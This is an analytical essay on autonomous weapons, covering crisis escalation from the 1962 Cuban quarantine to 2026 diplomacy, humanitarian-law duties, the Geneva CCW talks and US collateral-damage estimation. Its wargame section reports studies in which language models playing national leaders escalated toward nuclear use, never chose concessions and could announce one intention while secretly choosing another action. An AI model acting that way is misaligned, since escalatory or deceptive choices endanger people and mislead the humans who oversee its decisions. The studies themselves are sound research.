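Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832, would have recognised the reason for keeping ships out of Bravo's waters. In Bibliomania's online translation, he calls war "an instrument of policy" that must "measure with its scale". He cited the French Revolution as evidence, arguing that French armies fought with such energy because French policy had changed and brought in new means of war, not because the armies had partly escaped political direction, as some of his contemporaries thought.

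If war serves political objectives, an attack can hit a legitimate target and break no rule, yet still be a mistake because it loses an ally or spoils a negotiation. Governments also hold back force to stop a war from spreading, an aim that is especially hard to specify for an autonomous weapon.

### Cuba, October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and President Kennedy ordered the navy to stop ships carrying offensive weapons to the island. He called the operation a quarantine because other countries could have taken a blockade as an act of war. *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962*, the navy's official report from the Navy Department Library, lists the steps its captains could take. A destroyer would signal a ship to stop, then fire across its bow, then damage non-vital parts. The destroyer's crew could board by force, and if they met organised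 resistance, the navy was to destroy the ship.

Over the next few days, Kennedy used much less force than this. On 24 October several Soviet ships slowed or turned back. The White House told the carrier group due to intercept one of them, the *Kimovsk*, to watch her but leave her alone. That afternoon officials debated whether to stop any of the ships still heading for Cuba. George Ball of the State Department thought they shouldn't, because the Soviets seemed to have recalled every ship with weapons aboard. Admiral Ricketts, the navy's second-ranking officer, argued that it would look bad to declare a blockade and then stop nobody. The group gradually came to agree with him.

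The navy had already sent word that a Soviet tanker, the *Bucharest*, was not to get through. Early on 25 October a destroyer challenged the tanker by signal light. Its crew reported that it carried only petroleum, and photographs showed no cargo on deck, so the navy let it go on. The same morning, Kennedy ordered his forces not to make a Soviet-bloc ship the first one they boarded, because the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, seemed to want to avoid a direct clash. At 11 o'clock the deputy defense secretary relayed instructions for the navy to leave the *Bucharest* alone, board a ship from outside the bloc that day, but not a tanker, and be ready to stop another Soviet tanker the next day.

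The quarantine's own rules allowed the *Bucharest* to be boarded, which would have shown what it was carrying. (Lawyers still dispute whether the law on resort to war allowed the quarantine itself.) Kennedy also held back from a much larger use of force. According to a participant's recollection in Time, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended on 27 October that he attack Cuba within 36 hours, with 1,080 sorties on the first day. They believed that the nuclear warheads had not yet arrived. Thirty years later, Americans learned that 162 warheads had already been in Cuba.

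### What reached the ships

Political leaders often have good cause to keep their reasons secret, because an enemy who knows that a president badly wants to avoid a fight will take his threats less seriously. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy ordered that nobody leak the news that Soviet ships had changed course. On 27 October, according to the Navy Department Library, Khrushchev offered to remove the missiles from Cuba if the United States withdrew its own from Turkey. Kennedy privately agreed but told only a handful of advisers, so neither a ship's captain nor an autonomous weapon could have taken the agreement into account.

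The destroyers' orders expressed Kennedy's reasons as criteria that a lookout or navigator could check: a ship's flag, whether it was a tanker, and whether it was within 500 miles of Havana or the eastern tip of Cuba. An uncrewed patrol boat could apply criteria like these. It would have more trouble with the order that the first ship boarded should not be from the Soviet bloc, because it would need to know whether another ship in the fleet had already made a boarding.

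The instructions also changed faster than the ships could follow. According to the official report, a sudden change of policy on 25 October scattered some of the destroyers. One of them, the *Pierce*, went looking for a Lebanese freighter, the *Marucla*, and mistakenly closed on an East German cruise ship, the kind of ship Kennedy did not want boarded first. The *Pierce* shadowed the cruise ship until late that evening, when superiors decided to let her pass. The next morning a party boarded the *Marucla*, found sulphur, newsprint and trucks among her cargo, and left after half an hour. The boarding seems to have been mainly a demonstration, and a machine could not have inferred from the freighter alone why she was the right ship to stop.

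In November, enforcement at sea diverged from official policy. The quarantine resumed after a pause for negotiations, but according to the U.S. Navy, ships could not board a vessel without the Joint Chiefs' authority. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for McNamara, November 13* records that the government had never lifted the quarantine, although its ships now only hailed vessels bound for Cuba.

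### Escalation that nobody chose

Autonomous weapons could add to both kinds of unintended escalation, accidental and inadvertent. Escalation is *accidental* when a force does something nobody meant it to do, as when a missile goes off course. It is *inadvertent* when a force does what it meant to do, but the other side sees a more serious attack than anyone intended.

Part of the danger comes from software reacting to other software. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon let programs set the price of a biology textbook. Michael Eisen, a biologist who followed the prices, worked out that one program charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, while the rival charged about 1.27 times the first program's price. Each rule made some sense by itself, but together they raised the price by about 27 percent a round, until the book cost more than 23 million dollars.

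Two fleets of uncrewed boats could behave similarly if each answered an approach with a slightly bolder one. Neither navy could discover this in trials, because it would not have the other's software. Whether anyone could step in would depend on how fast the boats reacted. A quantity that grows 27 percent a round increases about 300-fold in 24 rounds. Boats that reacted to each other once an hour would take a day to get that far, which would give the two governments time to talk, but boats that reacted once a second would take 24 seconds. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the fear of such "flash wars". The fear rests mostly on analogies with other automated systems, since no two armed forces have yet fought a war this way.

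People misread signals too. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted a way to tell a submerged Soviet submarine to surface. The navy did not know whether its underwater telephones would work with Soviet ones, so an admiral suggested practice depth charges. Washington was to describe the signal to Moscow, but the description apparently never reached the submarines. On 27 October American ships dropped such charges around the B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. The charges did not reassure the captain, and members of his crew later disagreed about how close he had come to firing the torpedo.

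Restraint can also be a signal, but only if the other side believes somebody chose it. When an American destroyer came alongside the tanker *Bucharest* and let her go, Moscow could reasonably infer that Washington was being careful. If an autonomous boat had let her pass, Moscow might have drawn the same conclusion, or it might have thought the boat had lost its link, failed to recognise a tanker or run low on fuel. Leaders could announce that they had ordered the boat to hold back, but such a claim is easy to make and an adversary may not believe it.

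Governments may even want to appear less in control. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments in which automated nuclear threats seemed more credible because people had less control over them. Such a threat may deter an attack, but it also deprives a leader of the choice to hold back, as Kennedy did during the Cuban missile crisis. On 25 October 1962, the Joint Chiefs told commanders to be ready to strike Cuba's air defence missiles within two hours if one of them shot down a U-2 spy plane. When a missile shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot two days later, Kennedy decided not to order a strike.

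### Wargames with machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) reports an early wargame on these questions, run at RAND, an American research institute. The players commanded forces that included autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. To signal resolve, players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems. Wong and colleagues expected machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. One exploratory game can show that such escalation is possible, but not how likely it is.

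Later researchers gave language models the role of leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five models as leaders of imaginary countries, and all five showed some escalation. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were strongly affected by changes in how the scenario was framed.

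Payne, of King's College London, ran a longer experiment. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all now superseded, played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The models received descriptions of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without numbers. Occasionally the game replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the player whose action was replaced was told that this was an accident.

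The table shows how often each model reached a given level of escalation or went beyond it.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The first column may overstate how often a model fired a nuclear weapon, because some of the options above tactical use are threats. The last column represents only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, and the accident rule raised its choice to all-out war. GPT-5.2 had described one of these strikes as "strictly limited to military targets", but its opponent would have seen only an all-out attack.

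More strikingly, no model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, in 6.9 percent of choices. Deadlines also seemed to increase escalation a great deal. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

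A reply in War on the Rocks, a defence journal, suggests instead that the models may escalate because of the objectives the game gives them, rather than any disposition of their own. In its own games, the models had no specified goals and could describe their moves freely. The reply acknowledges that these games were few and do not show which of the changes mattered. If this explanation is right, whoever writes the objective has more influence than Payne's results suggest, but must also write down the limits that a human leader would take for granted. Kennedy's advisers, for example, did not need to be told that winning the quarantine mattered less than avoiding a nuclear war.

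These results are weak evidence of how weapons behave, because a model playing a president chooses among national policies, while a loitering munition checks whether radio emissions match a profile. They bear more directly on software that advises leaders and their staffs, where Rivera and colleagues also see a risk of automation bias. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) did study weapons, by adding remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles to a commercial tabletop game. But it simulated fights between companies of troops, not the governments that would have to decide what to do next. The 2020 game by Wong and colleagues came closer to covering both weapons and government decisions, though it represented the machines only through assumptions about how such systems would act.

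### Losses without crews

Uncrewed weapons could also make escalation easier to avoid. When a government loses a machine, none of its people are killed or captured, so it faces less pressure to retaliate. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes in response but, by his own account, cancelled them ten minutes before they were due, after learning that about 150 people might die. He called that "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". An Iranian commander claimed that his forces had deliberately spared a crewed American aircraft nearby. If that is true, the drone allowed both sides to act without killing anyone.

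The case only partly supports the argument. The lack of a crew made it easier for Trump to hold back, but it may also have made Iran more likely to fire. Governments may also send drones to places where they would not risk a pilot. Wong and colleagues found that crewed systems might deter an attack better than uncrewed ones, which makes sense if an enemy expects retaliation for a dead crew. Kennedy's response to the loss of the U-2 shows that a leader can hold back even after a death.

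The Global Hawk was also unarmed and under remote control. Its loss shows how a government may react to losing a machine, but not how it would react if a machine killed its people. If an autonomous weapon mistakenly sinks a patrol boat and kills crew members, the boat's government decides whether to retaliate.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met twice in the autumn of 2026, but the written results contain little about weapons. After Xi's state visit in September, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes China's version, which is nearly identical but uses the word "AI". The two armed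 forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

An incident channel could help in the situation that Payne's accident rule imitates, where one side knows that an attack was a malfunction and the other does not. It would work only if somebody recognised the malfunction quickly, admitted it and was believed. Neither government's description of the channel mentions autonomous weapons.

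The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's written account, Xi calls for the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but the account does not mention military decisions. The claim that the leaders reached an agreement on such decisions comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who made it on television the next day.

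Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent giving several versions of the understanding. The broadest, that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, could cover every identification and every shot. Another is that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The narrowest is that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved", which a president could satisfy by ordering an offensive and then letting weapons choose their own targets for a month. None of these versions specifies what involvement requires, and the crew's involvement did not prevent the shootdown of the Tornado. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen,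 2026).

Xi and President Biden had made a narrower but clearer commitment when they met in Lima in November 2024. According to the White House's written account, both affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

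## Humanitarian law as a layer of reasons

A government cannot suspend humanitarian law when a war is going badly, although it can drop a political aim at any time. Many of the law's rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Turkey have not joined the protocol, although the United States accepts many of its rules as customary law.

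The central rule is distinction. Under Article 48, the parties to a conflict must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective and those using a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires.

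### How the law reaches a weapon

The first route is weapons review. Article 36 of the Protocol obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". According to an event note on the website of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, these reviews take place during procurement, when buyers also specify how people and the machine will interact. Under the December 2025 draft from the CCW GGE on LAWS, the UN's expert group, states were not to make or acquire weapons that cannot be used lawfully, and could keep only the minimum needed for training and countermeasures.

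Lawyers reviewing a rifle can study what its bullets do to a body and leave the aiming to the soldier. With an autonomous weapon, they also have to examine how well it identifies targets, and trials provide only limited evidence of this. Suppose a weapon ignores a civilian lorry in all of 300 independent trials. The reviewers can then be 95 percent confident that it would attack fewer than about 1 in 100. If 1,000 lorries pass it in a week, a rate just below that limit would still mean almost ten attacks. The limit also applies only to lorries, roads and weather like those in the trials.

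Reviewers may disagree about what the weapon is. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) considers a network in which one sensor finds a target, a separate program validates it and whichever launcher is free attacks it. The combination can change from one attack to the next. Sari argues that under the expert group's latest wording, a sensor that is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare might need a review just because it could supply data to an autonomous weapon. It is unclear whether states intended this.

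The Protocol also requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, to teach the law to their forces and to issue orders that ensure compliance. A soldier therefore learns what the law requires from both her orders and her training, and if the orders are wrong, her training may still keep her from following them. An autonomous weapon has no such second source, so a mistake in its software or mission data will go uncaught unless a person is supervising.

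### Duties at the desk and duties at the target

Article 57 sets out the precautions attackers must take. It requires "constant care" to spare civilians, and its more specific duties fall partly on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The table groups the main duties by where people can carry them out. This grouping is an interpretation and omits proportionality, which needs separate, fuller treatment.

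| Duty | What staff can do at a desk | What depends on the scene of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Do everything feasible to verify the target | Study intelligence, check the lists | Whether the object is still what the folder describes |
| Choose means and methods that spare civilians | Pick the weapon, the hour and the angle | Late changes of aim |
| Warn civilians, unless circumstances do not permit | Send messages, drop leaflets | Whether people have left |
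| Prefer the less dangerous of two equally useful targets | Compare the candidates | The comparison itself, if the weapon picks among objects it finds |
| Cancel or suspend the attack when it proves unlawful | Pass on news from elsewhere | Nearly everything else |

Many states understand "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. By that standard, headquarters had met most of these duties before Ekelhof's F-16 pilot took off.

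The last duty is to stop an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The rule does not specify who must stop the attack or to whom these facts must become apparent. According to the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, the duty applies primarily to those who carry out the attack. But if a munition has no sensor for people near a radar and no link to anyone who can see them, the facts may never become apparent to anybody. On a lenient reading, the duty then never arises. On a stricter reading, which fits "constant care" better, attackers must make sure, where feasible, that somebody or something can notice such facts.

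The strict reading can't mean that every weapon needs a recall button, because artillery is lawful and nobody can call back a shell. But a shell is in the air for only a minute or so, while a loitering munition may search for hours. The duty to cancel therefore works in practice as a limit on how long people may leave a weapon unattended. That limit depends on the place, and might be hours over an empty stretch of sea but could be less than a few minutes on a street that buses use.

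### Whom the law addresses

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, told Reuters in March 2026 that some states want new rules to close supposed gaps in accountability. According to the Reuters report, which ThePrint carried, the law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. Both sides accept this but draw opposite conclusions.

If only people have duties under humanitarian law, then on one view a weapon does not have to understand distinction any more than a shell does. The commander has to know what the weapon will do and use it only where that would be lawful. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* takes this position. The opposing view is that people must also carry out these duties themselves. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that humanitarian law presupposes human combatants, and that its requirements to verify targets, anticipate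 civilian harm and weigh that harm against military advantage call for human judgement. On this view, a commander who hands these requirements to software has not met them, even if the software gets the answer right.

The Protocol's wording partly supports Asaro, since expecting and anticipating are things that people do. But it doesn't specify how soon before the explosion they must do them, or for how many targets at a time. A person can judge on Monday that, until Tuesday, anything emitting a certain signal in a certain bay will be a warship's radar. That is still a human judgement, and it may be a good one. The text seems to require human judgement about each *attack*, so much depends on what counts as one attack. The organisation Article 36 based its demands on this point in 2013.

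### Wood's defence of lawful use

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2026) argues that distinction governs attacks, so a weapon's limitations make it unlawful only where they matter. Wood thinks critics misread the rule when they object that autonomous weapons cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants. An anti-tank weapon that sometimes mistakes construction vehicles for tanks may be acceptable on an empty plain but not beside a building site. In wars between states, distinguishing military equipment is largely a matter of object recognition. In civil wars, where fighters may dress like civilians, a weapon could be set to treat people as civilians until they turn their weapons on someone. Wood concedes that it would then miss a lookout or a man directing mortar fire by telephone.

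The main example is an enemy command centre in a city. Between five and ten civilians usually work there, and Wood stipulates that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside, or send in a small armed drone that recognises combat dress with high reliability and weapons with medium reliability. The drone would kill all the soldiers and three to five civilians, because it would mistake mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood concludes that both options respect distinction, since the attacker directs each at a military objective, and that the law requires the attacker to use the drone because it kills fewer civilians.

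The example leaves out a third option, which is to turn off the drone's search for weapons. By Wood's own account, the drone finds the soldiers by their uniforms and makes its mistakes when it looks for weapons. With that search turned off, it would still kill every soldier but would spare the cleaners. If the software allows this, the duty to minimise civilian harm requires the attacker to do it, and launching the drone as described would break the same rule that Wood uses to exclude the bomb.

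It is also doubtful that the drone attacks the command centre at all. A bomb would destroy the building and kill civilians inside it, whereas the drone leaves the building standing and shoots people one at a time. Soldiers sent instead would have to apply Article 50 before every shot, treating anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian. Wood counts the whole raid as one attack on one objective, so the attacker would apply this presumption at most once, before launch. The drone still kills fewer civilians than the bomb, which is a good reason to prefer it, but this doesn't show that it meets the standard soldiers would have to meet in the same raid.

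Wood answers more generally that machines are not agents and so cannot attack anyone. They only "execute processes" that people started, as a shell follows its trajectory. This keeps responsibility with people, as tracing requires, but it creates a problem for tracking. If everything after launch is the execution of a process, a month-long patrol involves only one human act, just as a one-minute flight does. Wood accepts that a weapon with no limits on how long or where it operates could endanger large areas, and would have commanders judge whether it is predictable enough for the mission.

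Wood also relies on the Rendulic rule, named after a German general tried at Nuremberg, under which courts judge a commander by the information reasonably available to her when she acted. A pilot strafing a trench cannot see who is already wounded and is not required to know. Applied carelessly, the rule would reward a force for sending weapons with poor sensors. The duty to do everything feasible to verify targets should prevent that, since a commander who could have used a better sensor cannot use the limits of the worse one as a defence.

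### The ICRC's proposed limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to rule out some uses of autonomous weapons in advance. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on those that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. It also proposes limiting the targets of all other autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Earlier drafts of the UN text had included this limit on targets, but the July 2026 draft contained neither rule.

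The organisation finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of killing some unlawfully, including soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It expects such weapons to spread to armed groups and criminals, and to policing, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

Wood's argument doesn't refute this, because Wood is describing existing law, while the ICRC openly asks for rules that go beyond it. The choice is between judging each use on its facts and adopting a general ban that will sometimes forbid a harmless use. States adopted such a ban in the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines. The treaty defines the mines in almost the same terms, by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, and makes no exception for a commander who takes care and fences the minefield well. States can also withdraw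 from such a ban, and in 2025 five European states that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving the treaty.

The first of the ICRC's reasons is the most open to challenge. On a sealed-off front line with no civilians for miles, most of the risk falls on wounded and surrendering soldiers, who face a similar risk from artillery. The argument about spread does not depend on any particular battlefield, but it is harder to test because it relies on a prediction about what other people will do with the weapons.

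Restricting weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature makes particular sense for tracking. The working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. The bus can lose and regain its protection within an afternoon, and a weapon launched at noon would not detect the change. A tank's legal status changes much more rarely, so a description loaded before launch is more likely to stay true. The restriction does less to protect people nearby. A radar parked beside a clinic is still military by nature, so someone still has to consider the risk to the patients.

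### When nobody is there to refuse

International criminal law expects soldiers to disobey some orders. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a soldier accused of a war crime can use a superior's order as a defence only if she had a legal duty to obey it, she did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. A soldier's refusal is another way to apply the law in an engagement, and it can still prevent a violation after lawyers and commanders have failed to do so.

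On 29 October 1956 an Israeli border police battalion had orders to shoot Arab villagers who broke a curfew. The curfew began while many of the villagers were still at work, unaware of it. At Kafr Qasim one platoon obeyed and killed nearly 50 people as they came home. Officers in neighbouring villages had the same order but let people through. An Israeli court later convicted several of the men, holding that the illegality of such an order should be as visible as a black flag flying over it.

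If machines had enforced the curfew, they would probably have behaved the same way in every village. Good software might have spared everyone, but software that followed the order would have killed people in every village. Suppose ten operators must each carry out part of an unlawful order, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If one such operator sends the order to ten weapons instead, the chance of a refusal is 10 percent. Real soldiers follow one another's example, so the true difference is smaller.

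Refusal is not a reliable safeguard against unlawful orders. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, and few refused to take part, although one helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and some of the survivors. Machines do not take revenge, and designers could block attacks on certain targets, as Arkin did with the ethical governor. But the authority that gives an unlawful order can often have the block removed. Programmers and technicians can also refuse, but they usually do their work weeks before an attack, when the mission is still only a zone and a target profile and may look lawful.

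Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered in Geneva, responded to a draft that mentioned a "chain of human command and control" by saying that such chains must always be human. A chain can fit that description and still end with one person at headquarters.

### The Geneva talks in 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the report characterises autonomous weapons by what a system can do, not by what it was designed for. The report makes an exception for a "specific group of targets", which the chair took to mean a group determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. A system that chooses its targets from a general class is autonomous. This is clearer than the American directive, though it doesn't settle what happens when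 the formation scatters.

The wording on control changed too. The draft of December 2025 used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair used the phrase "control and human judgment" when presenting the final report. On a strict reading, the new wording requires only the judgement to be human. The chair said that the requirement was a means of ensuring compliance with the law of armed conflict, and that the report specifies how people exercise control and judgement. Turkey stated for the record that the relevant paragraph does not preclude autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. On that reading, a commander could meet the requirement entirely before the mission begins.

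Russia told the same meeting that human control is important but that each state should choose its form. Austria complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch likewise found that the report did not fully reflect the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

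The review conference in November had to decide whether to do that. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Most states favoured a binding agreement, and the conference ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Løvold, who writes for the advocacy group Lex International, describes how the text shrank during the last night. The term "protocol" was replaced by an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, which was presumed to be a protocol. That presumption was then removed. At about two in the morning the text still included "prohibitions and restrictions", but by half past three those words were gone, along with "negotiate".

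The decision to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 remained. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said the process should work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate. The instrument could still become a binding protocol, but that would take a further decision, which any one of the convention's 128 parties could block.

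## Proportionality and the estimate of civilian harm

Under humanitarian law, an attacker who has verified a military objective and taken all feasible precautions may go ahead knowing that some civilians will probably die, provided that the attack is proportionate. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm "which would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires the people who plan or decide on an attack not to launch it if it would break this rule.

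### Three judgements in one rule

Anyone applying the proportionality rule has to forecast an attack's civilian harm and military advantage and compare the two. The harm includes deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, which the ICRC collectively calls "incidental civilian harm". Under the approach set out by the research institute Chatham House (2018), planners first identify this harm, then decide how much weight to give it, and then compare it with the advantage.

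The military advantage of an attack can depend on more than the object attacked. Destroying a minor bridge may matter a great deal if it diverts enemy reserves from the main assault. According to CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, several states declared when they ratified the Protocol that they would consider the advantage of an attack as a whole, not only of its isolated parts.

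There is no agreed formula for weighing civilian lives against military gains. CCDCOE describes a "fairly broad margin of judgement", limited by what a reasonable commander would decide. Because the rule concerns what the attacking commander expected, the actual death toll doesn't by itself show whether an attack was lawful.

### From a target to a number

Armed forces have a standard procedure only for the forecast of harm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the American version. (A later version is classified, according to Defense Daily.) Before an attack, staff must answer five questions:

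1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within the weapon's reach?
3. Could another weapon, or another way of using this one, spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties would the attack cause?
5. Would the harm be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

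Analysts work through up to five levels and stop as soon as they can call the risk "low". The table simplifies the procedure for guided weapons.

| Level | What the analyst checks | What a "low" result allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is anything civilian within reach of any conventional weapon in the US inventory? | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | Is anything civilian within reach of guided weapons in general? | Guided weapons only |
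| 3 | Is anything civilian within reach of this particular warhead? | This warhead or one with a smaller reach, sometimes with a delayed fuse |
| 4 | Would the blast damage nearby buildings, given how they are built? | This warhead, normally exploding underground or inside the target |
| 5 | How many civilians would become casualties? | An attack within the casualty threshold, sometimes only at certain hours |

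At each level, the analyst draws a hazard area around the target or aim point. Its radius combines the weapon's effects with its likely error. At the first three levels, the edge is where a person standing in the open in a summer uniform has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. At level 4, the analyst assumes that civilians are indoors, where the main danger is a collapsing building, and so sets the edge by blast damage to buildings.

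If the area contains civilians or civilian objects, planners look for ways to make it smaller. They can set the bomb to explode underground, which stops most fragments but throws up debris. Setting it off in the air reduces the blast against buildings but puts people outdoors in more danger. They can also move the aim point, take account of walls that would shield civilians, or change the direction of approach, since most fragments fly forwards. Each restriction may make the mission harder or expose the attacking force to more risk.

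At level 5, analysts estimate casualties from a table of population densities. It lists types of place, such as apartment blocks, schools, hospitals, shops and stadiums, and gives the number of people per 1,000 square feet by day, by night and during special events such as religious holidays. Regional commands fill in the figures for their own areas and can replace them with better local intelligence. For each building or outdoor area, the calculation is:

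casualties = (affected floor area ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

The casualty factor, the share of people likely to be killed or injured, is either 0.25 or 1.0. It is 1.0 for people outdoors and for indoor spaces at least partly in the inner half of the hazard radius, and 0.25 for indoor spaces only in the outer half. Analysts add up the results, include any known human shields and victims of toxic releases or flooding, and round up.

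They then compare the estimated total with the "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a threshold in the rules of engagement. If it exceeds this threshold, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they have delegated it.

### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs warn commanders that these figures are not "ground truth". The method excludes passers-by whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty, such as drivers and pedestrians. It also excludes weapon malfunctions and secondary explosions, in which a bomb sets off fuel or ammunition at the target. The worksheet has no line for patients who die a week after a strike because their hospital lost power.

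The Joint Chiefs exempt tank guns, machine guns and many aircraft cannon from the formal estimate of civilian harm, because the danger comes from where the rounds land rather than from a large explosion. An uncrewed ground vehicle armed with a machine gun would probably be exempt too, although the law of proportionality would still apply.

The most important omission from the estimate is the chance that analysts misidentified the target before calculating the harm. The Joint Chiefs report in a footnote that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. If analysts mistake a family home for a barracks, the estimate includes harm to the neighbours but not to the family, who are assumed to be enemy soldiers.

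### Forecasts and later counts

In June 2015, Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. According to documents reported by The Intercept (2022), the estimate of civilian harm listed a shed as the only civilian structure at risk. The explosives in the factory blew up, and at least 70 civilians died, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike*. The US chief of targets still defended the estimate as accurate, because the method does not count secondary explosions.

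Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, found in a Dutch defence ministry report that the Dutch officer who could have vetoed the strike knew the damage might exceed the estimate. He let the strike proceed, but he had a reason for doubt that the estimate did not contain. A weapon given only the estimate's result would not have had that reason.

In March 2017 a US-led coalition aircraft dropped one guided bomb on two snipers in a building in Mosul. CENTCOM, the US command for the region, concluded that the bomb had set off explosives in the building, killing 101 civilians sheltering on the lower floors and four next door. The forces involved did not know that anyone was sheltering there, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ISIS Explosives Contributed to 105 Civilian Deaths in March Airstrike*. CENTCOM still judged that the choice of weapon had appropriately balanced the need to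 stop the snipers against the risk of collateral damage. That judgment may be correct in law, given what the attackers knew, but they had underestimated civilian deaths by more than a hundred.

These cases are public because they went so badly, so they can't show how well the method works in an ordinary strike. Its radii are rounded up to be cautious, and it may often overestimate harm. Defense Daily reports that a 2018 study found nobody had ever calibrated the process with real-world data. Calibration might reveal forecasts that are too low, as well as strikes that commanders now reject but could safely approve. The Pentagon replied that it routinely updates the method with data from weapons and strikes.

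Calibration also requires reliable counts of the dead. Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm* cites an internal US review that found aerial video had missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases where investigators on the ground later found them. Airwars counts at least 8,198 civilian deaths from the coalition's war against Islamic State, while the coalition has admitted 1,437. The New York Times visited a sample of strike sites and found hundreds of deaths that the military had not counted. If the military misses most deaths, its forecasts of civilian harm will look more accurate than they are.

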